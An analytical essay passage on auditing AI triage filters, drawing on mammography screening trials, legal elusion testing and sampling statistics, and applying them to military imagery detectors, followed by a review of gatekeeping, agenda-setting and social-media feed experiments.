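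The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The researchers divided the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers, so sensitivity in the AI group was 338/(338 + 82). If all 76 extra cancers would have caused symptoms within two years, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening or later, and a few might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer two years early can still save a life, but it is different from preventing an interval cancer.

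At least one radiologist read every image in MASAI, including images of cancers that scored 3. This makes the design safer than most sensor triage, but also means it can never eliminate more than half of the readings.

### Images that nobody reads

The Spanish trial, AITIC, was closer to what military filters do than the chest X-ray simulation, in which a low rank only meant a longer wait. AITIC tested a strategy that counted low-risk exams as normal with no human reading (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*).

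The trial ran in Córdoba from March 2022 to January 2024 and included 31,301 women. Each woman's exam went through both AI triage and standard screening. In the AI process, two radiologists with AI support read only the exams that the software scored 8 to 10, and exams scored 1 to 7 went unread. In standard screening, two radiologists without AI read every exam, so no woman was cleared on the software's score alone. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the counts behind most of this table.

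| | Standard reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that people read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women called back for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Readings per cancer found | 316 | 100 |

The AI strategy found 30 more cancers than standard reading did, with 63.6 percent less reading. Because standard reading ran in parallel on the same women, the researchers could count cancers in the exams the AI strategy left unread, which a unit that reviews only flagged images cannot do. Of the 19,917 unread exams, 11 had a cancer that the standard readers found, or about one in 1,800.

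The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Standard reading missed 54 of them, and the AI strategy missed 24, including the 11 in unread exams and 13 in exams its radiologists did read. Some of the 13 may have been omission errors like those in the British eye-tracking experiment, but it is unclear whether the software had marked them. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a page by Transpara's maker, compares the 54 with only the 11. The fair comparison is 54 with 24, which still favors the AI strategy by a wide margin.

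The filter can only remove exams, so it found none of the extra cancers. In the exams that passed the filter, the standard readers found 187 cancers and the readers with AI support found 228, a gain of 41. The filter lost 11, which leaves the net gain of 30. A hospital that kept the AI support but also had two people read the low-risk exams might have found about 239 cancers, but it would have needed 39,834 more readings, or about 3,600 for each extra cancer. Most hospitals short of radiologists could use that time better. Still, when an agency adds a filter and a detection aid together, a better total does not prove that the filter lost nothing.

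The 11 are also a minimum, because a cancer in an unread exam went uncounted if both standard readers missed it. According to ScreenPoint Medical, only one of the two readers had spotted the cancer in 91 percent of the cases, which is ten of the 11. So little overlap suggests that there were more. If each reader independently spots a share p of such cancers, then:

(cancers both spot) / (cancers only one spots) = p² / (2p(1 − p)) = p / (2(1 − p))

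Since both readers spotted one cancer and only one of them spotted each of the other ten, each reader's chance of spotting such a cancer, p, is about 1/6. Both readers should then spot one such cancer in 36, so the unread exams would have contained about 36 cancers, or one per 550 exams. The estimate is fragile because it would fall to 21 if both readers had spotted two of the 11 cancers instead of one.

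Nine of the 11 cases were in tomosynthesis exams, which combine X-rays from several angles into a layered image. Tomosynthesis accounted for fewer than half of the exams, and the AI strategy did not significantly change the number of cancers found in them. With ordinary digital mammograms, the strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. Eleven cases are too few to be sure that the filter is worse at tomosynthesis, but a filter can perform well on average and still be weak with one type of sensor.

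AITIC missed its target for the call-back rate. The researchers had predicted that this rate would also be noninferior, within a margin of 5 percent, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Veeva. It rose by 14.8 percent (confidence interval 9.0 to 20.6), so even the lower bound exceeded the margin. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* wrongly reported that the rate was noninferior.

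The failure is less serious than it sounds. The extra call-backs involved about 220 women and led to 30 more cancers, or roughly one in seven, about the same as for the other call-backs. Precision stayed at 13 percent. The AI strategy moved along the trade-off between misses and false alarms, and it may have been a trade worth making. (The extra cancers included a disproportionate number of very early ones, some of which would never have become dangerous.)

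### Interval cancers as delayed feedback

AITIC could not measure interval cancers. If only one strategy found a cancer, doctors treated it, so it could not appear later as a cancer the other strategy had missed. MASAI could measure interval cancers because each woman had only one kind of screening, but those cancers did not show which step had failed. The AI might have given a cancer a low score, or it might have given a high score and two radiologists still missed the cancer.

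Counting interval cancers takes a lot of record-keeping. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) studied a Swiss program in a region whose registries record every cancer. The researchers matched those records with earlier screenings that had ended without a cancer diagnosis. They retrieved the old mammograms, mixed them with 90 normal ones, and had three radiologists read them without knowing which were which.

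In the 119 cases that they could fully analyze, the radiologists agreed after discussion that 37 of the old mammograms, or 31 percent, should have led to further tests. The other 69 percent had no sign clear enough to justify them. Some of these tumors had probably not yet grown enough to show, so even a perfect reader would have some interval cancers. The interval cancer rate is mainly useful for comparing two methods, or one program over time.

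The feedback is also slow. Of the 119 cancers, 63 percent appeared more than a year after the screening. MASAI screened its last participants in December 2022 and published its interval-cancer results in January 2026. A screening program that made a bad change to its software today might not have a full count of the consequences for about three years.

A cancer detector can look much better or worse depending on how long researchers follow patients. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system on old mammograms from 115,973 British women and followed the women's records for 39 months. In that time, doctors diagnosed 2,001 cancers: 876 from the original screening, 336 between screenings and 789 at the next one.

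The software detected 91 percent of the 876 cancers that radiologists had found at the time. It detected 54 percent of all 2,001 cancers, including those found later, compared with 44 percent for the first human reader. The 91 percent figure overstates the software's sensitivity because of verification bias, since it leaves out the cancers that radiologists missed. The 54 percent figure understates it because some of the cancers found later did not exist yet when the images were taken.

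### A threshold that no longer fitted

Kelly and colleagues also ran Google's system on 9,266 new exams at 12 sites in London. The threshold turned out to be wrong, but this did not affect anyone's care because they ran the system silently.

The researchers had chosen the threshold using data from 2016, but the live test took place in 2023. After about two weeks, the software was flagging 11.3 percent of women at one screening service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8 and 5.3 percent. The researchers raised the threshold, and the software's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent. The only problem was the threshold, because the software still ranked exams about as well as before, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 in both the old and the new data.

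The older data showed a sign of the problem. Among one manufacturer's machines, the software flagged 10.9 percent of exams from a newer model and 6.3 percent from an older one.

The team noticed the error within weeks because it produced false alarms. If the error had instead lowered sensitivity, confirming the drop would have taken far longer, because screening found only 73 cancers in the 9,266 exams, even with radiologists reading all of them.

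Software can also fail before it scores an image. In a 2023 study in Aberdeen, an old coding error ended computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women, or 29 percent, never reached the AI. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* also reports that the AI did not read another 1,260 exams that fell outside its criteria. All of these women were still screened because people read the mammograms anyway. In a system that shows people only flagged images, an image that never reached the software would look the same as one in which the software had found nothing. The safe rule is to send unprocessed images to a person.

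### The rules on autonomous reading in 2026

On September 2, 2026, Berlin-based Vara announced the first European certificate for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. Constantin reports that the certificate covers organized screening of healthy women, not patients with symptoms, and that at least one radiologist must read all remaining exams. According to MedTech Dive, the software is in class IIb, for medium- to high-risk devices, and its introduction depends on each country's guidelines.

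Certification does not amount to trial evidence, and Constantin points out that Vara's headline study tested a different way of using the software. That study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describes a German program in which two radiologists independently read every woman's mammograms. AITIC more directly tested removing human readers, but with another company's product.

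Other authorities have not gone as far. Britain's screening program requires two human readers, according to Kelly and colleagues. In March 2026, ScreenPoint Medical wrote that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covered autonomous use of Transpara, the use AITIC had tested. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies and concluded that the evidence supports AI as a second reader and for triage, but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists. The review covered only work published through 2025, so it did not include AITIC or MASAI's interval-cancer results. Its other main finding, that accuracy varied so much among programs that each one needs to test the software locally before using it, still stands.

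The AITIC researchers would require automatic image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the software before anyone uses their strategy in practice, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. Vara says its monitoring system tracks each site's threshold, equipment, call-back rate and cancer detection rate, and returns a site to full human reading if any of them moves outside set limits.

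This is a sensible safeguard, and an army could copy the automatic return to human reading. But the small number of cancers at each site limits how quickly it can work. A site that screens 1,000 women a month would expect to find about six cancers, and by chance alone would find three or fewer in about one month in eight. A limit strict enough to detect a halving of sensitivity within a month would therefore cause frequent false alarms.

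### What carries over to war

The trials show that people can view fewer images without finding less. In Córdoba, radiologists who saw about a third of the exams found 15 percent more cancers than radiologists who saw them all. Analysts who have far more imagery than they can view could plausibly gain even more, because without triage no one would look at most of it.

It is much harder to know whether a particular military filter has this effect. Mammograms are among the most uniform images anyone collects. In Germany, for example, every woman has the same two views taken of each breast. Yet seven years and some new machines made Google's threshold wrong. Military detectors must handle changes of season, terrain and sensor within a single campaign.

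Vara's monitoring also depends on a fairly stable rate of cancer. If a site that normally finds six cancers per 1,000 women finds three for several months, something is probably wrong with the screening, because cancer does not become half as common in a season. The number of enemy launchers in an area can halve quickly if they drive away, so a similar drop in detections would be weaker evidence of a fault. There is also no equivalent of a cancer registry that would eventually list the launchers everyone missed.

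Tumors also do not adapt to the filter. If tomosynthesis is a weak point, cancers will not become more common in women screened with it. But an enemy who discovered that a detector did badly with one kind of sensor or terrain would put as many launchers as possible where those conditions applied. Within weeks, the miss rate measured in a military trial could be far below the real one, even though the trial was sound.

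The AITIC design would transfer fairly well to military and intelligence imagery. Some analysts could search all the imagery of an area without software while others worked only from the software's flags, and the unit could compare what each group found. The amount of work depends mainly on how rare targets are. If one tile in 10,000 contained a target, analysts would have to look at about 2.5 million tiles to match AITIC's 252 cases. At a minute per tile, that would take one person 21 years of eight-hour workdays.

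An exercise would take much less work. If an army hid its own launchers so that one tile in 100 contained one, 25,200 tiles would be enough, or about 53 shifts for one analyst. The army would know where every launcher was, so it could count those that both the software and the analysts missed, which AITIC could not do with cancers. But the exercise would measure performance only against the army's own vehicles, hidden the way the army thinks an enemy would hide them. The army would also have to repeat the exercise often, because an enemy can change its netting in a night, far less than the 22 months AITIC took to enroll its participants.

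## Auditing what the filter discards

An exercise shows how a filter handles vehicles that the army itself has hidden. To learn what the filter misses in real imagery, someone has to check the items it discarded. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that however many flagged items people check, the results put no useful limit on the number of targets the filter missed.

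### Elusion tests in lawsuits

Lawyers have a lot of practice at checking what a filter discards. In an American lawsuit, each side has to hand over relevant documents that the other side requests. A large company may hold millions of emails, so its lawyers search them by keyword or with software that learns from their decisions, and never read most of the rejected documents. To check the search, they can run an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the rejected documents and count the relevant ones. The share of relevant documents in the sample is an estimate of the elusion rate, the share of all rejected documents that the search should have flagged.

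The city of Rockford, Illinois, sued the drug company Mallinckrodt over the price of a medicine for infant seizures. The two sides agreed to search documents by keyword, and the city also asked to sample the documents the search rejected. It wanted 95 percent confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, which requires at most about 2,400 documents, regardless of how many were rejected. Mallinckrodt objected that sampling would be expensive. In its *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found the sample reasonable, partly because the company had offered no evidence of the cost. The court also remarked that litigants may prefer not to know what a search missed because the results are sometimes bad.

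A sample of that size can be hard to interpret. Favro was the court's special master in a 2023 patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL, which he describes in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of 590,706 rejected documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08 percent. O2COOL then asked for another search, which included two people's names and returned 28 documents. All 28 were relevant, and none had been in the sample. Favro concluded that the elusion rate might be "misleading" and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search.

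The sample had an 89 percent chance of containing none of those 28 documents, so missing them was not really a failure. Its two finds in 2,397 documents already implied that roughly 490 relevant documents were still in the pile, though with so few finds the number could have been anything from 60 to 1,800. The search under test had produced 54. A search can therefore have a tiny elusion rate and still miss most of the relevant documents.

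Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, warn lawyers against reading an elusion rate of 3 percent as a sensitivity of 97 percent. (Three of the five work for Relativity, which sells review software.) To get from one to the other, you need the size of the pile:

sensitivity = found / (found + elusion rate × size of discard pile)

In the tile example with the strict threshold, the filter discards 998,040 tiles, 40 of which contain targets. The elusion rate is only 0.004 percent, but the filter has missed 40 percent of the targets. Favro mentions 2 percent as a benchmark that parties might agree on, which here would allow nearly 20,000 missed targets.

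### Errors outside the discard pile

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article by a consultant who advises plaintiffs, criticizes the elusion test for assuming that reviewers made no mistakes with the documents they read. In its invented example, a search appears to have found 76 percent of the relevant documents, but the figure falls to 37 percent when auditors also sample the documents that reviewers accepted and rejected.

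A real review had a similar gap. The law firm Redgrave compared generative AI with a 24-person team using older software on the same 45,004 documents. The AI found 88 percent of the relevant documents and the team found 64 percent, according to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*. But an elusion test, which checked only the documents the software had discarded, had put the team's sensitivity at 100 percent, ACEDS reports. The software's discard pile did seem to be clean. The team had missed relevant documents because reviewers opened them and marked them irrelevant, and the test didn't include those.

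Some judges now insist on the broader check. In a 2025 case about insulin prices, Express Scripts wanted to leave documents that had been through quality control out of its validation sample, but the judge required samples from the full set, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). She accepted the company's promise to aim for a sensitivity of at least 70 percent. That target may be reasonable for emails, because the law requires only a reasonable search. It would be a poor fit for missile launchers, because a filter could meet it and still miss 30 percent of them.

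Military units can apply the critics' point by rechecking the flags that analysts reject. In the tile example, analysts wrongly reject 12 real targets among 1,912 rejected flags, or one in 159, whereas the discard pile has one target in about 25,000 tiles. Rechecking every rejected flag would take the whole team about a day, far less time than any other available audit, although the second analyst may well reject the same launchers for the same reasons.

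### How many tiles a random audit needs

When a random sample contains no targets, auditors can use what Ahmadia and colleagues call the Rule of Three. With 95 percent confidence, the true rate of targets is below about 3 divided by the sample size. The table applies this rule to the tile example. The sample size of 6,000 is the default for testing search terms in Hedin's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, a protocol for lawyers.

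| Discarded tiles sampled | Chance of finding no target | If none turn up, missed targets could number up to | Lowest sensitivity still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 3,000 | 2% |
| 2,400 | 91% | 1,250 | 5% |
| 6,000 | 79% | 500 | 11% |
| 75,000 | under 5% | 40 | 60% |

A sample of 1,000 discarded tiles could contain no targets even if the filter finds only one target in 50, though a commander might take the empty sample as good news.

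To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 40 targets, the unit needs to sample about 75,000 tiles. At 2,000 tiles a day, this would take the analysts more than five weeks if they reviewed nothing else, or about two years if they set aside 5 percent of their time. Measuring sensitivity is much harder than finding one target. A sample of 75,000 would contain three targets on average, and three finds would be consistent with 8 to 117 missed targets, or a sensitivity between 34 and 88 percent.

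Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show why rarity is so expensive. If auditors sample from all the tiles, flagged or not, the number they need is:

n = S × (1 − S) / (w² × prevalence)

Here S is the sensitivity and w is the standard error the auditors will accept. If S is 0.6, w is 0.05 and there is one target per 10,000 tiles, n is 960,000, almost the whole day's output. Hedin acknowledges that at very low prevalence there may be no sample size that is both manageable and informative, and tells lawyers to look for other kinds of evidence.

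Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that auditors need a large sample, however cleverly they choose the tiles, unless they assume something about where the misses are. To reliably rule out m missed targets in a pile of N items that contains none, they must examine on the order of N/m items, even if they choose each one based on what they have already seen. For 40 targets, N/m is about 25,000, and 95 percent confidence roughly triples that number. Any method that examines far fewer items therefore depends on an assumption, which an enemy may be able to make false.

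These figures are also correct only if auditors recognize every target they see. If they found only 27 percent, as the smartphone players did with the rarest items, they would need about 280,000 tiles instead of 75,000. Adding known targets to the audit sample, as airports do with X-ray images, would show what share of targets the auditors find. Ahmadia and colleagues also recommend hiding the original classification from auditors, because those who know the software rejected an item may be inclined to reject it too.

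### Sampling near the threshold

The most obvious assumption is that missed targets tend to score higher than empty ground. In the tile example, 30 of the 40 missed targets are among the 8,129 tiles just under the strict threshold, less than 1 percent of the discard pile. A random sample of about 800 of those tiles has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one target.

If auditors sample some tiles more heavily than others, they have to correct for it. Marchant and Rubinstein do this by weighting each result. For a count of missed targets, their estimator becomes:

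missed targets ≈ (1/n) × Σ (y_i / q_i)

The auditors make n draws. For draw i, y_i is 1 if the tile contains a target and 0 if it doesn't, and q_i is the probability of picking that tile on a single draw. A target found in a heavily sampled area counts for less because its tile has a large q_i.

Suppose the unit spends one day checking 2,000 randomly drawn tiles, half from the 8,129 near the threshold and half from the other 989,911. Each target it finds near the threshold stands for about eight. It would typically find four, which gives an estimate of 33 missed targets there, close to the true 30.

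The other half of the day would almost certainly turn up no targets, because those 989,911 tiles contain only ten and 1,000 draws have a 1 percent chance of hitting any of them. If one did turn up, it would stand for 990 targets, and the estimate would be far above the true ten. An audit near the threshold is a good way to count launchers that score 0.48, but analysts would learn almost nothing from it about a new type of launcher that the detector treats as background, or about netting good enough to push the score close to zero.

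The near misses are still worth counting, because the commander can use them to see what a lower threshold would gain. Auditors can also use other clues to choose tiles, such as tree lines near roads or places that have changed since the last image. Marchant and Rubinstein also update the probabilities after each batch of results. In their experiments, this matched or beat simpler methods in six of seven test cases. Every tile that might contain a target must have some chance of selection, however small. If auditors skip the deep forest because nobody has ever found anything there, weighting can't correct for the omission.

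### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, works with two detectors:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Suppose detector A finds 60 launchers, detector B finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. A found 30 of B's 50, so its sensitivity is about 60 percent, and the estimated total is 100 launchers (60 × 50 / 30). The unit also learns of the 20 launchers that only B found. The estimate of 36 cancers in the unread exams of the Spanish trial AITIC used the same reasoning, with two radiologists in place of the detectors.

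The formula is accurate only if B is as likely to find a launcher that A missed as any other. Netting makes this untrue because it hides launchers from both detectors. Suppose again that 50 launchers stand in the open and 50 under netting, and that each detector finds 90 percent of those in the open and 30 percent of those under netting. Each detector finds 60, and about 45 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 80 launchers, so A appears to have a sensitivity of 75 percent when its true sensitivity is 60 percent. Together the detectors have found 75 launchers, so the unit would think that they had missed five when they had missed 25.

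Analysts can correct some of this by doing the calculation separately for launchers in the open and launchers under netting, since the netting is visible on the ones they found. In this example, that gives the right answer for both groups. But nothing in either list would reveal launchers inside barns that neither detector can see into. The best second detector would use a different kind of sensor, such as radar alongside a camera, because two networks trained on the same photographs will probably share many blind spots.

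Analysts have to review the second detector's flags too, which could double their work. A unit could limit the extra work by running the comparison on one randomly chosen day in ten.

### Planting targets

Random audits take a lot of work mainly because the auditors have to find real targets. They can avoid that search by planting images of known targets. If a unit puts 100 images of launchers into the stream ahead of the filter and the filter flags 60, the estimated sensitivity is 60 percent, with a standard error of about 5 points. That is as precise as the random audit of 960,000 tiles, which would contain about 96 real targets. Analysts don't have to review the planted images, so the unit can remove them as soon as the filter has scored them.

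The result applies only to the planted launchers. If the images are copies of old training examples, the filter will look much better than it is. A network may also respond to a faint edge around a pasted vehicle that no person would notice. Planted images are most useful for detecting change. A unit could run the same 100 through the filter every morning, and a drop from 60 passed to 30 would reveal a faulty update or a raised threshold. The unit would not learn from this test that the enemy had bought better netting, because the planted launchers would still be under the old kind.

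Vehicles parked on real ground test much more of the process, because a satellite has to pass over them in whatever weather there is and the flag has to survive ranking and review. But vehicles and crews are expensive, so tests use small numbers of them. If the whole process finds 12 of 20 hidden launchers, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. Photographing the same 20 launchers again the next day adds less information than photographing 20 different ones, because a launcher that was well hidden the first day is probably still well hidden.

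Armies already hold suitable exercises. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) described taking a portable detection system called GAMBLER to exercises in Germany, the Philippines and the Army's National Training Center. Units can use it to train a new model in the field in hours or days. Counting the army's own vehicles that such a system missed should cost little extra.

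### Working back from an attack

When a hidden launcher fires, investigators can pull the stored images of the site from the preceding days and ask an analyst to search them. A launcher is much easier to see once you know it is there, so they should mix in images of similar places where nothing happened and not tell the analyst which are which, as the Swiss researchers did with old mammograms. If the analyst can't find the launcher either, a better detector might not have helped.

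Attacks are too few and too unrepresentative to give an elusion rate, but one known miss can lead to others. In the O2COOL case, someone who knew the case suggested two names, and the extra search based on them found 28 documents that a random sample had no realistic chance of finding. Analysts could similarly search the discard pile for tiles that look like the one with the missed launcher. This takes hours rather than weeks and can uncover a type of launcher that the filter scored close to zero, but it can't start until something has gone wrong.

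### Stored images, logs and staff

All these methods except planting targets and staging vehicles require someone to have kept the discarded images. Storage space on the ground may not be the main difficulty, since Whitworth said that NGA stores more than 290 petabytes in Amazon's cloud. Filtering images in orbit, as Pierson recommends, makes keeping them harder, but satellites could still send down a random one in 1,000 of the tiles they reject. In the tile example, that would be about 1,000 tiles a day, which would add little traffic and be enough to build up an audit sample.

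The logs that investigators use to trace a single miss are also useful for audits, provided they include the model version and the score of every tile, flagged or not. A million scores take up a few megabytes, far less than the images, and without them auditors can't later sample tiles that scored near the threshold.

Frequent updates make a random audit harder. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees hold only if the filter and the audit rules are fixed before anyone examines the results. Developers should retrain the detector on targets that the audit found, but they then need a fresh sample to test the new version. After a two-year audit, a unit would have results for a detector it had long since replaced. Planted images work much better with frequent updates because the unit can run them through each new version before switching to it.

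Finally, an audit needs staff, preferably people who aren't responsible for the filter. In the Rockford case, an opponent who wanted the documents asked for the test, and a court backed the request. A military filter has no such opponent. The people who would gain most from an audit may never learn that the software missed anything, while the analysts and their commander lose review time immediately and may get bad news from the results. An agency would therefore probably have to reserve the hours in advance and give them to a separate team.

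### What NGA tells its users

In August 2024, NGA announced a pilot program to accredit computer-vision models. By May 2025, it had drawn up criteria for a model card, a standard document that describes a model, and had accredited two models, one for Maven. The program's criteria cover accuracy, reliability and security compliance, according to MeriTalk (2025). Such testing can measure what share of the objects in a test set a model detects, but not what an accredited model is currently missing in the field.

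NGA also labels some products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’: NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says* reports that the label includes a matrix showing whether a machine analyzed the image, distributed the product, or both. Software fills in the matrix for each product. Whitworth said that commanders, the defense secretary and the president need this information to judge the risk and ask further questions. NGA would not release the template or its full text.

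As NGA has described it, the label shows readers how a product was made but not what the software left out. A map showing no launchers in a valley could carry the same label regardless of how sensitive the detector was, or whether it searched the whole valley or only the half that wasn't under cloud. Another line on the label could give the area searched, the detector's threshold, and the latest test result, for example that the model found 60 of 100 planted launchers. That line would be useful to an enemy, so NGA would have reason to classify it, but the commander using the map could still see it.

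## Gatekeeping, agenda-setting and recommender systems

A commander looking at a map of detections, like someone reading a newspaper, sees only what someone or something else has selected. Media researchers have studied this kind of selection since the 1940s, and in recent years they have also run large experiments on the software that selects posts on social media.

### Channels and gates

Gatekeeping theory began with a study of food. In 1942, researchers from the State University of Iowa interviewed housewives in a Midwestern town to learn why families ate what they did. Kurt Lewin's *Field Theory in Social Science* (1951) argues that most food that reaches the table gets eaten, so the main question is how it gets there. Food moves step by step through channels, such as shopping or gardening, and a "gatekeeper" decides whether it enters a channel and moves on. In this town the wife controlled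 every channel except gardening, which she shared with her husband. Children controlled none but had some influence because they could refuse what was on their plates.

Lewin thought the theory applied to any organization with channels and gates, and gave the path of a news item as an example. He added that some gates run on "impartial rules" rather than anyone's decisions, which fairly describes a detector with a fixed threshold. Anyone who wants to change what gets through must first find out who controls the gate.

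Which foods reach the table also depends on what people think of as food. Live grasshoppers are edible, but Americans don't consider buying them. An object is in a similar position if a detector's label set has no class for it. Analysts can reject what the system shows them but, a little like children being served a meal, they can't reject something that never reaches them.

### One editor's rejects

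The journalism researcher David Manning White tested Lewin's idea at a Midwestern morning newspaper in February 1949. His subject, called "Mr. Gates" in *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964, a reprint of his 1950 article), chose the paper's national and international stories from the copy that three news agencies sent him. For a week he kept all the stories he rejected in a box beside his desk, and each night after work he spent up to two hours writing his reasons on them. He used 1,297 of the roughly 12,400 column inches of copy he received that week, or about a tenth.

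White's count suggests that the size of the page mattered more than the editor's opinions, although White concluded that the choices were "highly subjective". Some of them plainly were. Mr. Gates rejected one story with the note "He's too Red" and marked 16 others "Propaganda".

| Reason for rejecting a story | Times given |
|---|---|
| No space, or would use it if there were space | 640 |
| Dull, trivial, badly written, objectionable or overdone | 423 |
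| Waiting for a later version | 172 |
| Too far away or too regional | 76 |
| Used another agency's version, or other | 22 |

Nearly half of the 1,333 reasons were about space. As the evening went on the pages filled up, so a story that could have made the front page at 8 o'clock might not get in at 11. Mr. Gates's standard rose with the hour, much as a team's effective threshold rises when it has too many flags to review. (An editor explaining himself at one in the morning may also find "no space" easier to write than a less flattering reason.)

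The editor told White that he liked stories that fitted his newspaper's editorial policies, so some of his preferences were partly the newspaper's. Reese and Ballinger, in *The roots of a sociology of news*, contrast White's focus on one man's reasons with Warren Breed's 1955 study of how news organizations teach reporters to follow policy.

The agencies had also made most of the choices before Mr. Gates saw anything. Gieber (1956) studied the wire editors of 16 Wisconsin newspapers and, as White recounts, found that they were "passive" and did little to examine incoming news critically. Whitney (1982) cites a study of 24 Iowa dailies that relied on a single Associated Press wire. The researchers ranked 13 categories of news by their share of the wire and by their share of the papers, and found a rank correlation of 0.915, where 1 would mean identical order. White's figures for Mr. Gates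 give a rank correlation of about 0.64, so his selection followed the wire's order less closely, but his three largest categories were also the wire's three largest.

An analyst who confirms or rejects a detector's flags probably reproduces the detector's mix of objects. If nearly all the correct flags are trucks, nearly everything the analyst reports will be trucks, however carefully the analyst judges each flag.

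### What people think about

In the early 1960s the political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the media often fail to tell people what to think but are "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested this during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the answers with coverage in the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town. The correlation they published in 1972 was about 0.97.

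This figure is remarkably high, but it compares the average priorities of one group of voters with the media's priorities at one time, so it can't show whether the media influenced the voters or the reverse. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder therefore ran experiments, reported in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982), in which they edited newscasts so that some viewers saw more about a particular problem. Those viewers generally came to rate the problem as more important.

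In a later overview, McCombs reports that the vast majority of comparisons between the media's ranking of issues and the public's give correlations of 0.5 or more. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe the evidence as mixed but mostly positive. The effect is strongest for issues that people don't experience directly, such as foreign policy. A commander a hundred miles from the front is in a similar position, because most of what the commander knows about a valley comes from the map. A map full of launchers will therefore make launchers the main subject of the staff meeting.

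The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that power can also keep a matter from coming up. They imagined a professor who plans to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then sits in silence. The minutes would show no dispute. A triage algorithm that discards a launcher leaves a similar gap in the record, since nobody decided to leave the launcher alone or knew there was a decision to make.

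Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the idea of a "nondecision" lumps together covert control and a general bias in the system. The distinction is useful for sensor triage. A label set may lack an ambulance class because nobody thought to include one, which better testing could fix, or because someone removed it to keep ambulances off the map, which would be misconduct. The map would look the same in both cases, so an investigator would need a record of who changed the label set and why.

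### Experiments on social media feeds

A recommender system on social media collects posts that a user might see, predicts how the user will react to each, and ranks them by a weighted total:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

Suppose a ranking system counts a like as 1 and a reply as 10. A post with a 15 percent chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores 0.15. A post with a 5 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a reply scores 0.25, so it ranks higher, even if people reply only because it annoys them. Critics worry that such rankings increase affective polarization, which is hostility toward the other political party.

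*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which academics working with Meta replaced ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Other experiments in the project reduced posts from politically like-minded sources or removed reshared posts, and *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that neither change made attitudes less polarized.

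An experiment on X offers one explanation for these null results. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no such effect among those already using the algorithm. Neither change affected polarization or party loyalty.

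Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed afterward. This is plausible, and the data on whom people followed support it. But the users who chose a chronological feed may have differed from the rest in ways that nobody measured.

The same thing could happen with sensor triage. If a unit turned its filter off for a week to measure its effect, analysts might keep returning to the places they had learned to watch while using it. The unit could then conclude that the filter had little influence.

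In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the ranking itself, using a browser extension to reorder the feeds of X users. A language model checked political posts for eight kinds of antidemocratic or hostile attitude and marked those with at least four. After a week of seeing far fewer marked posts, people felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, while people who saw more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both 95 percent confidence intervals came close to including zero. Anger and sadness shifted while people were using the feed, but not in the survey afterward. Likes, reposts and time on the site did not change significantly.

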